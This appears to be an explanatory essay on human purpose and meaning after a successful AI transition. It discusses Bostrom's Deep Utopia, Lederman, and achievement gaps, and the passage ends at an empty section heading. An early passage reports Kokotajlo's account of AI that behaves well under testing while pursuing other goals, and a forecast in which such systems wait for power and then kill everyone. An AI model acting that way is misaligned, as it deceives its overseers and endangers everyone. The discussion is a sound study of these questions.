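# Whether AI going well raises as hard a question as AI going wrong: human purpose after a successful transition

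## The argument and the three claims inside it

Most research and commentary on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is about preventing disaster. A smaller number of philosophers, journalists and essayists ask what becomes of human purpose if the disaster never comes. They imagine a world in which medicine has cured the common diseases, everyone has enough food, housing and money, and the machines that brought this about still do what people want. A doctor in this world has mostly healthy patients, and when one falls ill, a machine finds the cause sooner than she would. A teacher's pupils learn more from a machine tutor than from him. A parent reads to her daughter at bedtime, knowing that the household's machine reads better, never tires and is better at judging what frightens the child. Nobody has harmed these three people. The trouble, if there is any, is that each used to make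 a difference that nobody else would have made, and no longer does.

The picture is imaginary, but AI has made it much less remote. As of December 2026, the leading systems can work as agents that take on a task, plan the steps and carry them out with little supervision. In *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, Rafizadeh recounts how thousands of OpenAI's agents, working together, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, then a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Everyday work is changing less evenly. In a July interview for Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby said that AI was already very useful for writing code and was becoming so in law and call centres, but that companies had not yet rebuilt themselves around it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to surpass people at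 essentially everything within a few years. *What if Everything Goes Right?* (Burke, 2026) takes that forecast as a reason to think about purpose now.

### What success would mean

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *superintelligence* as a mind far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, including original scientific work, wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not a superintelligence, because it could only play chess. A machine that was better than doctors at diagnosis but very bad at comforting patients would not be one either.

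*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, explained why this is difficult in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Developers train a modern system rather than writing a goal into its code, and whatever goals it has grow out of the behaviour that scored well in training. Kokotajlo compared it to a call-centre worker who seems to want only to solve the caller's problem but may care more about whatever the pay depends on. A misaligned system could likewise behave well under testing and pursue something else later. In one ending of *AI 2027*, such systems wait until they have enough power and then kill everyone. That would be an *existential catastrophe*, a term that covers human extinction and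 the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

In the happier ending, the systems stay aligned, scarcity disappears and almost nobody has a job. But alignment alone would not give the doctor, the teacher and the parent that comfortable world. Kokotajlo pointed out to Douthat that rulers today, even dictators, need their people's work, which gives them some reason to treat people tolerably. Whoever commanded an obedient superintelligence would not have that reason. A successful transition, in the sense used here, therefore needs aligned machines, tolerable politics and widely shared wealth.

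In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls the result a *post-instrumental* world, where no practical end requires human effort. This goes further than the end of paid work. If machines took over only paid jobs, doctors and teachers would be unemployed, but a parent would still be the best person to raise her daughter. In a post-instrumental world, a machine could raise the daughter as well or better, at least if raising a child well is a matter of results.

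In *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) wrote that Bostrom had moved from the existential threat of superintelligent AI to an "existentialist" threat. An existential threat is a threat to people's existence. An existentialist threat leaves people alive but takes away their reasons for doing anything, a worry associated with the existentialist philosophers of the last century. Burke suggests that the gradual collapse of meaning may be the "true existential threat" of AI. That is correct only if the collapse would be permanent and would cost humanity most of what it could have been, as the definition above requires, and not if people were unhappy for a few decades while they got used to the machines.

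### The argument

Set out in full, the case for treating success as a problem runs like this:

1. AI developers may succeed. They may build a superintelligence that stays aligned and whose benefits reach nearly everyone.
2. In the world that follows, machines do every useful thing better than any person can.
3. People draw much of their purpose from being useful, that is, from doing things that others need and that would go worse without them.
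4. So a successful transition would put human purpose, meaning and identity in real doubt. (This is the *purpose claim*.)
5. The doubt would reach everyone, nobody has an agreed answer to it, and decisions taken during the transition may settle how people live for a long time afterwards.
6. So the question of what people are for is as hard as the problem of preventing an AI catastrophe. (The *parity claim*.)
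7. Researchers, journalists and governments nonetheless give the question far less effort than they give to misinformation, biased algorithms and similar topics.
8. So it gets too little attention. (The *neglect claim*.)

Almost all of this appeared in *Artificial intelligence and the future of humanity*, a short essay that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published in The Strategist in October 2023. The essay listed disinformation, unemployment and killer robots as only the most immediate concerns. It acknowledged that alignment was urgent, but called the question of where people would be left "even if we get it all right" the biggest facing humanity now and arguably the biggest ever.

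The purpose claim depends on the third premise, about usefulness. Burke defends it with work by the psychologists Morris Rosenberg and B. Claire McCullough, who found three elements in the feeling of mattering: others depend on you, regard you as important and pay attention to you. Only the first is clearly about usefulness. The daughter can regard her mother as important, and listen to her, without thinking that her mother reads aloud better than a machine. The Strategist's essay also allows for this, since it says that only a human can fully be a parent, spouse or friend to another human, but it raises the concern that machines that simulate empathy may weaken these relationships too.

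Other writers think the premise exaggerates what usefulness ever did for people. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that neither leisure nor economic necessity guarantees a meaningful life. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* argues that a life without wage work loses some particular sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough. This limits the purpose claim, but it covers only wage work and leaves open whether the same holds for someone whose unpaid efforts also make no difference. Faster, Please!'s *The AI singularity … then what?* (August 2026) rejects the worry altogether, arguing that everything known about people suggests they would not find paradise boring.

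The other extreme is the idea that nothing needs solving once the dangers are out of the way. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. Anyone who accepts the purpose claim has to think there is at least one other obstacle.

### Why the claims need separate evidence

People who make one of the three claims usually make the others in the same breath. None of them follows from the rest.

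Suppose the doctor does lose her sense of purpose. Dying in a catastrophe might still have been far worse for her, and a reasonable number of philosophers may already write about cases like hers. The purpose claim would then be true and the other two false.

The parity claim can also be true by itself, though this is less obvious. Whatever made life worthwhile before AI, such as love or the worship of God, might go on doing so afterwards. Saying what that thing is, and why it makes life worthwhile, could still be as hard as aligning a superintelligence. In that case AI would have added nothing to the problem, and the problem would not have been overlooked, because thinkers have worked on it since the time of Aristotle and Ecclesiastes.

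The neglect claim can be true even if the question has an easy, comforting answer. If people would adapt to a post-instrumental world without much trouble, a modest amount of good research could show that and spare everyone the anxiety. If nobody did that research, the question would be neglected, but there would be no crisis of purpose and the parity claim would be false.

The neglect claim also depends on which topic human purpose is compared with. The editors who introduced Huang's *Beyond optimization* in June 2026 wrote that "we" had spent much energy on how AI might go wrong and far less on what going right would look like. Bostrom complained instead, in *Nick Bostrom* in the Czech weekly Respekt, that people who discuss AI going well stop at unemployment and a basic income. Neither remark compares human purpose with misinformation or bias, and neither comes with a count. A count would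 not be enough to establish neglect anyway, because a topic can get less attention than another and still get as much as it deserves. There is also anecdotal evidence against the claim. In November 2026 alone, Burke published his essay, and Hanania, in *Humans Were Never in Control*, attacked the journalist Kelsey Piper's recent essay "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?"

### As hard in what sense?

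Calling a question "as hard as preventing catastrophe" can mean that as much is at stake, that it is as difficult to answer, or that it is as urgent. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, whether numbers exist independently of people who count is an extremely difficult question, but leaving it unanswered for another century would do no harm.

Some writers consider the stakes higher for loss of purpose than for the standard disasters. In a 2024 column for Prospect, the philosopher Sasha Mudd imagined a transition to a fully automated society without harm or disruption, and asked whether anyone should want to live there. She argues that working things out for oneself teaches people to tolerate frustration, weigh evidence and question their own prejudices, and she expects a society that takes every shortcut to lose these virtues. She calls this the gravest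 of the dystopian prospects, worse than rogue AI. The mechanism is plausible, but she doesn't compare this loss with the death of everyone alive, which she would need to do to support the ranking.

The case for parity looks stronger on difficulty. Alignment researchers can recognise some failures, such as a system that lies to its users or behaves differently under test. Philosophers have no comparable check on an account of what makes life meaningful, and the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) reports that they have not reached a consensus even on what the phrase means. Yet it is somewhat odd to treat this as the difficulty that counts, because plenty of people live meaningful lives without a theory of meaning, whereas nobody expects to align a superintelligence by instinct. The teacher's practical difficulty is finding something worth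 doing from day to day, and he may manage that long before philosophers agree.

The last claim is about timing. Hammerton expects many readers to see meaning in a post-instrumental world as a low priority for now. Bostrom's answer is that civilisation is approaching a point where it will choose what kind of future it wants, and should prepare for that choice. Hammerton thinks this answer is good but underdeveloped. *What Will We Do With All That Free Time?* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Wisdom of Crowds, suggests that postponing the question may already have been a mistake. It argues that engineers spent the last century building tools to help people work, on the unspoken assumption that work is the purpose of life, and that they might have built different tools if they had thought the purpose was to pursue beauty. The idea is attractive but almost impossible to test.

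### Two meanings of "what humanity is for"

The word "for" makes the question ambiguous in another way. Philosophers distinguish meaning *in* life, which a particular person's life can have or lack, from the meaning *of* life, the point of the human species existing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analytic philosophers now work on meaning in life, and comparatively few on the species. Most of them also treat meaning as a matter of degree and as distinct from happiness. The comfort of the imagined world therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor could be perfectly content and still have a less meaningful life than before.

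A *cosmic purpose*, by contrast, is an end that humanity as a whole exists to serve. The most familiar candidates are religious, though some philosophers have proposed accounts that do without God. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Nine Billion Names of God", which The Walrus (2024) retells, monks in Tibet believe that humanity exists to write down all the names of God, a job that would take 15,000 years by hand. They bring in computers, which finish in three months, and the stars go out. The computers have fulfilled humanity's purpose rather than defeated it, and no further task remains for anyone.

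*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) raises both questions almost side by side: what role people will have once AI exceeds them at nearly everything, and whether humanity was only ever a transitional stage whose purpose was to produce AI. A person could answer yes to the second and still find her own life full of meaning, or believe firmly that God made humanity for a reason and still not know how to spend her time.

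Douthat combined the two at the end of his interview with Kokotajlo. After a long discussion of arms races, deception and extinction, he asked Kokotajlo to suppose that the world does not end and human work no longer matters much. He asked what the purpose of humanity would be then, and what Kokotajlo would tell his children their adult lives were for. Kokotajlo called it a tough question and said he stood by his answer much less than by the rest of what he had said, because he had spent most of his time thinking about other things. He had been thinking about AI for about a decade, so this is a small piece of evidence that the question is neglected, though it comes from one man.

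He said his children would not take part in the economy in any normal sense, and would spend their time on "video-game-like things" that people do for fun. He would still want them to be good and wise, because goodness and wisdom are worth having whether or not they help anyone get a job. He said he did not know what humanity's purpose would be, and asked Douthat what it was *now*. That is a fair reply, because if nobody can name humanity's purpose today, it is hard to show that AI would take it away. But it does not help a person whose purpose is easy to name, such as a teacher who wants his pupils to learn.

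Douthat said he had a religious answer but would save it for another conversation. He offered *Star Trek* instead, in which people who have ended scarcity explore the galaxy. Kokotajlo liked the idea of ending poverty, disease and war and then expanding into space, but said "it would be the A.I.s doing it, not us". Machines would do the designing, planning and strategy on human instructions, and people who tried to help would only get in the way.

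## Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks whether the things people do in their spare time, such as the games Kokotajlo's children would still have, would keep their point once machines could get every result sooner and better. The book takes the form of a week of lectures by an older version of Bostrom. Students interrupt, the lights fail, and a dean stops the last lecture before he can reveal the meaning of life. Handouts and long stories about a fox, a pig and a space heater appear between the lectures.

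Bostrom does not think this world is near. "We appear in no imminent danger of running out of woe", he writes, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews. He imagines such a world to separate reasons for acting that usually occur together. For example, a mother who teaches her son to swim makes him safer, enjoys the afternoon and carries on something her own father did for her. As long as drowning is a danger, nobody has to work out how much the other two reasons are worth. Bostrom removes the danger so that he can examine those reasons on their own.

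### Five utopias

The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Book Review* that most older utopias still have problems but handle them better. People fall ill, for example, but the hospitals are good and free. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), had heard of a people who believe the afterlife is just like this life except that the cows give more milk, though he wasn't certain the story was true. Bostrom suggested repeating the improvement. The afterlife's afterlife would have sweeter fruit, the one after that would have softer beds, and continuing this way would eventually lead somewhere very strange.

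He distinguishes five kinds of utopia, each of which removes something that the one before it left in place:

1. *A utopia of government and culture.* Laws, institutions and customs are as good as they can be. Injustice and misrule disappear, but people still have to grow food and nurse the sick.
2. *A post-scarcity utopia.* Everyone has plenty of goods and services, so want disappears. Medieval peasants dreamed of something like this in the Land of Cockaigne, where the feasting never stopped. Bostrom thinks that people with full fridges are already some of the way there, and that they don't feel as if they live in a utopia.
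3. *A post-work utopia.* Machines do practically all the jobs, and nobody has to earn a living. People still have to brush their teeth, keep fit, study if they want to know things, and bring up their children.
4. *A post-instrumental utopia.* Those private chores and projects lose their practical point too.
5. *A plastic utopia.* Human nature stops being fixed. People can change their bodies, moods, abilities and desires more or less at will, a power that Bostrom calls "autopotency", according to *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book from the website ToSummarise.com.

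A *solved world* is one where technology has matured, government is good and no practical problems remain. Bostrom defines mature technology as control over nature close to the physical maximum.

Plenty alone may not end work. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that later generations would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps a quarter less than they did then. They took most of their gains as extra consumption, and much of that went on *positional goods*, which are worth having only if other people have less. Two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht can't both have it, however much the economy grows. Some people would therefore want more even in a solved world, but they couldn't get it by working, since an AI would do any job better and more cheaply.

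Bostrom calls the loss of jobs *shallow redundancy* and regards it as a fairly superficial problem. His remedy is a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through pursuits such as sport, art, nature, food and conversation. Hammerton found this part of the book persuasive, and the fact that children and retired people already manage without jobs gives it some support. *Deep redundancy* means that a person's efforts make no useful difference even to her private aims. The doctor from the imagined world at the start could respond to shallow redundancy by giving up medicine and learning the cello. If she is deeply redundant, she could have the skill of a great cellist tomorrow without practising, and a machine would still play better. The third premise of the purpose argument, that people draw much of their purpose from being useful, is much more alarming if redundancy is deep.

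### Shopping, exercise, learning and children

Bostrom examines how far deep redundancy reaches by taking one activity at a time. He supposes that some technology delivers the activity's result without the activity, and asks what reason a person would still have to do it. An everyday example, from the episode description for EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, is whether you would bother going to the gym if a pill worked better.

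Many people shop for fun. Suppose a system knows a woman's taste better than she does and sends her the lamp she would have chosen after a month of searching. If she goes to the shops herself, she will probably come home with a worse one. She might still go for a day out with a friend, because she likes looking at lamps, or because she wants the room to be her own work. That last reason largely survives, because a room furnished by a machine isn't her own work, even if it suits her taste exactly. But she now has to care more about having chosen the lamp than about how good it is.

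Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, so running would no longer benefit anyone's heart or waistline. Someone who loves running could still do it for the effort and the cold air, but a person who hates it and runs only for her health would have no reason to continue, and would presumably be delighted to stop.

Learning is a more serious case. Bostrom supposes that an AI could edit a person's brain so that she wakes up speaking Portuguese, and he devotes a five-page handout to whether this would be feasible. Unlike a machine tutor, the edit would leave her with nothing to do. A student who wants to *know* Portuguese should take it, but one who wants to *learn* it, because she enjoys puzzling out a sentence and finally understanding it, should refuse. People in a solved world could understand far more than anyone does now, but they might lose the value of having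 reached that understanding by themselves.

Parenting is the hardest case, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* uses it to show how far Bostrom's scenario goes. A woman who turns down the perfect lamp loses out herself, but if a machine would raise her daughter better, her refusal harms the daughter. Ginevra Davis, who reviewed the book in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, concludes that every hour of what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" would do the child some harm. The parent's enjoyment of raising her child would do little to justify that harm.

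A better defence is that the girl may want her mother to read to her, even if a machine reads better. A machine can't satisfy that wish, so handing over the bedtime story would be a loss to the child as well as to the mother. Most families already know a couple who are kinder, richer and more patient than they are, and nobody concludes that the children should move in with them. That suggests people have never judged parenthood by results alone, although the gap between two human families is much smaller than the one Bostrom imagines between parents and machines. But the defence depends on children continuing to want their parents, and Bostrom is not sure they will. He told Greenberg that the preference for real people over artificial companions might turn out to be a hang-up of older generations, which people who grew up with the machines wouldn't share.

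In all four cases the practical reason disappears but another remains, sometimes enjoyment and sometimes the fact that a particular person did the thing. Enjoyment is easy to come by in a solved world. Bostrom's defence of life there depends a good deal on how strong the second kind of reason is.

### Bostrom's lines of defence

Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Demands such as paying rent and brushing teeth have always given people's lives a shape. He asks what would give life a shape without them, or whether everyone would become a "contented pleasure blob". He answers by adding good things one at a time, for readers not satisfied with those already listed. Before he starts, he notes that ending the misery in human and animal lives might be reason enough to want such a world, even if he could add nothing.

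Bostrom begins with pleasure. Philosophers tend to pass over it quickly, which he thinks is a mistake. He says pleasure is intellectually uninteresting but may be the most important item on the list, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could try the pleasures mature technology would offer. The usual objection is that artificial bliss is squalid, like a drug habit. But much of what is wrong with a drug habit is the damage it does, and the pleasures he has in mind would have no bad aftereffects.

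He then adds quality of experience. A person could take pleasure in something that deserves it, such as beauty, an important truth or someone's goodness, which is how some religious traditions have pictured heaven. She could also enlarge her capacity to appreciate such things. Alexander imagines people with minds that can appreciate art as far above Shakespeare as Shakespeare is above a tree frog. Someone who lives for a very long time might run out of profound things to discover. Bostrom partly accepts this worry, but observes that not every good loses its value in the same way. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a two-hundredth birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

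So far the people in this world are only spectators, so Bostrom adds activities that people value for themselves, such as making music, walking in the hills or talking with friends. Someone who walks for the sake of walking loses nothing when a machine can reach the summit faster.

Many activities need a goal, though, and *artificial purpose* supplies one. Golfers adopt the goal of getting the ball into the hole so that they can play golf, not because they need the ball to be there. The goal has to include a restriction on the means, because otherwise a golfer could pick the ball up and drop it in. This comes close to the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In a solved world, the restriction would also rule out asking the AI. The objection that a machine would do it better then fails, because the machine would not be doing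 the same thing.

For readers who think such goals are fake, Bostrom offers purposes that come from ties to other people and to traditions. Suppose Anna wants Ben's wishes to come true because she cares about him, and Ben wants her to do something herself. Anna then has a purpose that she did not invent and that no machine can take over. Greenberg suggested the example of a wedding speech. A couple who ask a friend to speak may be disappointed to learn that she had an AI write the speech, however good it is. Similarly, if robots performed all the rituals of a religion, its people would not have kept the tradition going. Bostrom expects ties like these to provide most of the natural purposes in a solved world, meaning those that people don't simply make up.

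He also thinks there may be many "quiet values" that people can hardly notice at present because more urgent needs obscure them, as sunlight hides the stars. While people are hungry or in pain, it would be wrong to worry much about honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. Bostrom argues that it would make sense to care much more about such things once those problems were solved. The idea is appealing, but it offers hope more than an argument, because he cannot say much about values that he believes are still mostly hidden.

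### Why contentment is not enough

Boredom would be one of the easiest problems to solve in a plastic world, because people there could change their states of mind. They could even make themselves feel that everything is deeply significant. Alexander points out that people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives, and the technology Bostrom imagines could supply such experiences on demand.

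Purpose is different because it isn't only a feeling. Bostrom described a purpose to Greenberg as something worthwhile that a person has to work at for some time, using a range of her abilities. Whether she has to work at it depends on her situation. The teacher whose pupils learn more from a machine could take a pill that made him feel they depended on him. He would be happier, but they still wouldn't depend on him. Alexander says this feels like cheating, and he reads the rest of Bostrom's proposals as attempts to satisfy people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating.

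According to hedonism, the teacher has lost nothing if he can't tell the difference, and good enough pleasure would solve the problem of purpose. Most people don't believe this about the rest of their lives. They would rather have a faithful spouse than one whose affairs they never discover. Anyone who agrees with them has to accept that engineered contentment could leave the teacher's problem unsolved.

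Bostrom concludes that purpose would shrink but not vanish. People would have any number of artificial purposes and a smaller supply of natural ones, most of them social. He is more hopeful about meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life involves orienting oneself towards what is good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom concedes that people in a deep utopia would fail this test, since the machines would produce the value. He replies that a person can also orient herself towards the good by loving and appreciating it, which she would have more opportunity to do in a world full of good things, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough.

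To support this, he proposes a theory on which the meaning of a life is an "encompassing transcendental purpose", roughly one that takes in most of a person's life and comes from beyond her everyday concerns. A life spent producing good or loving it can fit this description. On this theory, the doctor could have a very meaningful life without ever making a difference to a patient again. For readers who reject the theory, Bostrom adds that the beauty and pleasure of the life might make up for any shortage of meaning.

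Bostrom's view supports a moderate form of the purpose claim. He told Greenberg that he was ultimately optimistic, but that people might have to give up some of their values or rethink them fairly fundamentally. He gives much less support to the parity claim. In the same conversation, he said that somebody should ask what happens if everything goes well, but that most of our time should go towards getting there without destroying ourselves first.

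### Objections to the thought experiment

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never says how the different goods compare. To show that intense beauty compensates for a lack of meaning, rather than just suggest that it might, Bostrom would need to explain how much each contributes to a life, and he doesn't. He also doesn't defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, so a reader who prefers Metz's theory has little reason to switch. A reviewer quoted in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* makes a similar point more harshly, saying that Bostrom surveys every possible answer and then runs out of time on page 427.

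Hammerton allows that technical value theory may not have been the aim, and Bostrom has said much the same. He described the book to Greenberg as an experience rather than an argument for a thesis. He hopes that whoever has to decide what the future should be like, perhaps people at an AI company or in a government, will read it first and decide in a more generous and open-minded spirit. That is a reasonable defence of the book, but his optimism still rests mostly on intuition. Pessimists would need the same scale of values to show that deep utopia would be a bad place to live, and they don't have it either.

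Alexander objects that some of the listed ways people could give each other purpose are gimmicky. For example, one person might promise to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save. A plastic world makes this worse, because the first person could edit the misery away at any moment, and the climber would know that. Every purpose that depends on somebody else's wishes has the same problem. Still, wishes can matter even when people could give them up. The mother in the imagined household could ask a machine to remove her daughter's desire for a bedtime story, but preferring that to reading the story would be a strange kind of love.

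He is also doubtful about sport. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she could lift in two years, and there would be little reason to hold the competition. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would win. Perhaps competitors could agree not to look at the forecasts and to use standard bodies, just as golfers agree to use clubs. Alexander answers that almost everything would then depend on where the rules drew the line between talent and unfair advantage, and that this line would be hard to draw.

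Bostrom argues that people with vastly greater intelligence might be able to work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, religious rituals would lose their point for anyone who took part because they believed. He suspects that if one is true, going to church would become like filing taxes. The first claim seems right, but the second is doubtful, since plenty of believers are already certain that God exists and do not find worship a chore.

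Alexander's favorite proposal, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to create zones where utopia is switched off. A climber who wants real danger could go up a mountain where no machine will save her. But suppose she falls into a crevasse, changes her mind and screams for help. If the machines rescue her, she was never in real danger, but if they don't, a supposedly perfect society lets a woman die while she begs for her life. Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word in advance, but the danger is real only if she is prepared to go without one. Inside the zone, her efforts have a practical purpose, which is to get down alive. So people in a solved world could have real purposes if they wanted them badly enough, but only by leaving that world for a while.

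Alexander would have liked to see all this in a story. Bostrom includes many pages of fiction, but none of it is obviously set in utopia, and Alexander doubts that he himself could write a convincing story about people there whose lives look both happy and meaningful from outside. Writing such a story is a fair test of whether anyone can picture utopia, but not a very good test of whether it would be worth living in. *New Book Summary* reports Bostrom's reply to the charge that utopia would be boring, which is that people want good lives, not dramatic stories. Alexander himself gives the example of an English gentleman who walks his dog, drinks his tea and reads Jane Austen by the fire, and who is probably quite happy even though nothing happens to him.

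The philosopher Miloš Agatonović (2025) makes a more basic objection, arguing that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and the meaning and values of human life. People have traditionally realised themselves through work, and he warns that a world of autonomous machines might leave humanity enslaved by its own ideas.

How strong this objection is depends on what counts as work. If work means having a job, the objection is about shallow redundancy, and many people without jobs have meaningful lives. If it means skilled effort, a man who builds a chair by hand in a solved world is still working, even though he could have had a better chair in a second. If it means effort that somebody needs, Bostrom agrees that it would mostly disappear, but he spends most of the book on what could replace it, so the word "overlooks" is unfair. The disagreement is then about whether anything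 could replace it. The connection Agatonović describes seems too tight. A woman who spends her last year in bed, talking to her children and listening to music, does no work in any of these senses, but few people would say that the year had no meaning.

Other critics doubt that the world would stay solved. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that Bostrom discusses competition but underrates it. Natural selection needs only traits that pass from parent to offspring and affect how many offspring there are. Once an AI can copy itself and pass on a stable design, it can found a lineage, and the fastest-growing lineages will fill whatever space they can reach. Even if they spread at almost the speed of light and use nearly all the available energy, the supply is finite. Anyone who wants to turn a mountain into candy will have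 to compete for it with ten thousand superintelligences. Schwitzgebel thinks the competition could be friendly, and that it would give everyone something difficult and important to strive for. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, similarly complains that some people will always be more privileged than others.

A world government might be able to stop such a lineage before it got going, but Schwitzgebel guesses that any such arrangement would be unstable, because a single escape would be enough to start the race. Even if he is right, the competitors he describes are superintelligences. An ordinary person could contribute no more to their struggle than to a peaceful solved world, and would probably be in much more danger. Competition would bring back practical problems, but the teacher or the doctor could not help solve them without first changing into something that could compete.

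Davis thinks people would change. She finds it odd that Bostrom, who has long argued for enhancing human beings, says so little about how anything other than humans would fare in his utopia. She says that people with desires that evolved on the African savanna would not go on running a perfectly malleable universe; they would want to be different, and most of the inhabitants would be new kinds of mind. Bostrom partly agrees. The website for *Deep Utopia* describes human nature as fully malleable in the world he imagines, and he told Greenberg that people presumably shouldn't insist that humans keep exactly their current form for millions of years.

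He has a good reason to start with people as they are, though, because they are the ones who have to decide whether to enter a solved world. Changing them also doesn't fully settle the matter. The mother could have a machine remove her wish to make a difference to her daughter, and her redundancy would no longer trouble her. But before the change, she might well regard that wish as part of loving her daughter, and refuse.

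## Lederman on discovery and on being needed

The mother who refuses to give up her wish to make a difference may be right about how much that wish matters, or she may simply have grown up in a world that taught her to have it. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Harvey Lederman tries to decide between these explanations in his own case. Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, writes that about once a week since the release of ChatGPT he has found himself frozen by the thought that someday everyone will lose their job. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the essay on his blog.

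Lederman dreads what people would lose if machines took over all work. He makes no forecast, and he would feel the same dread whether it happened in two years or in two hundred. He considers two arguments that the loss would be irreparable, one about discovery and one about service to others, and rejects both. He still feels the dread, and he ends by explaining it as a kind of grief.

### Being first

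Lederman grew up in a house where scientists were heroes, and he came to think that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. He also loved the polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogsleds. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, saw Amundsen's flag and was devastated to have come so far "without the reward of priority". He died on the way home. In 1926 Amundsen flew over the North Pole in an airship, and by then exploration on skis was out of date.

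The same could happen to exploration in mathematics and science. Only one person can be the first to see a place or prove a theorem, so whenever a machine makes a discovery, no human can make it first. Even if the supply of interesting theorems is endless, that would help little if a machine could always prove the next one sooner. If discovery is valuable in its own right, humanity would then have permanently lost something valuable.

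Lederman would partly like this to be true, but he has come to think it isn't. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin and saved perhaps millions of lives. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, Lederman thinks nobody would conclude that Fleming's life had gone any worse, because Fleming relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien did not. On this view, a discovery matters because of what it brings about, which may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a real problem.

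The alien example is too easy, because the alien never told anyone about penicillin. Suppose instead that it had landed in 1900 and handed out penicillin in every town. Fleming could still have noticed the mould in his dish and been delighted to work out what it did, but he wouldn't have saved anybody. A superintelligence would be much more like the alien that shares what it knows. It would leave people the joy and the understanding, but solve the real problems before they could.

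The example also does little to persuade someone who values priority for its own sake. Scott crossed the same ice as Amundsen and reached the same place, and nobody's health depended on who got there first. If only the consequences count, he lost little besides fame and was wrong to be devastated. He could answer that he had wanted to be first, and that the penicillin example doesn't show this was foolish. He could even agree with Lederman about Fleming because the alien wasn't competing with him, but an AI that people built to work on their own open problems would be competing with them.

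A better answer to Scott is that being first could never have been what makes most lives worthwhile. It is a positional good, which Amundsen could have only if Scott did not. Nearly everyone in history discovered nothing of note, and many of them had good lives. If machines get to everything first, a few people will lose something they reasonably care about, but the purpose claim is supposed to apply to everyone.

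Lederman still cares about discovery. His training taught him to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it. He accepts that some understanding, perhaps of mathematics or of human existence, is good in itself even if a machine reached it first. Some philosophers would go further and say that philosophy is a way of life, a constant self-examination that needn't arrive at an answer. He disagrees because he thinks philosophy aims at the truth as much as physics does, but he expects people to keep weighing the arguments for themselves even if machines find all the new ones.

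Alex Fischer, one of Lederman's readers, works on the physics of quantum computing and explores caves as a hobby. He commented that deep caves are the last places where humans can go to map something unknown. If AI made him obsolete as a physicist, he said, he might make caves his life's purpose, at least until robots could explore them too.

### The achievement gap

A nurse or a cabinetmaker can achieve a great deal without being first at anything. In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation also threatens this broader good. Scripter (2024) writes in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that they assess an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person's own actions caused it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They think automation tends to weaken all of these except the last. An *achievement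 gap* exists where people could once achieve something through their work but no longer can.

One of their examples is a warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm and is afraid to depart from it. Scripter replies that choosing a route through a warehouse was never much of an achievement. He thinks it is clearer to say that the worker has lost autonomy.

He accepts that real achievement gaps will appear, but not that people will therefore achieve less overall. If an AI recognises skin cancer better than a doctor does, she loses the achievement of spotting it herself, which is a difficult skill to acquire. But diagnosis is only a step towards curing people, and with the AI's help a less specialised doctor in a remote town can save patients who would otherwise have died. Scripter calls this *achievement spread*. Doctors also gain time for other demanding work such as surgery,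 which he calls an *achievement swap*. An economist told him that statistical software had done this for economics by taking over onerous calculations, which left researchers more time for the conceptual work of modelling.

Both effects require that a person still have something difficult to do. Scripter imagines a healer who can cure any illness with a touch of her hand. However many people she cures, it is hard to call this an achievement, because it takes her no effort. He argues that medicine will not be like this in the near or middle term, since the rest of a doctor's work will still be hard. A post-instrumental world would be worse, because the patients wouldn't need the healer's touch either.

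Scripter quotes Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, who argue that under full automation people could no longer rationally intend to bring about valuable results through work. For example, someone who knows that a machine is about to cure a patient can't sensibly set out to cure him.

### The case for service

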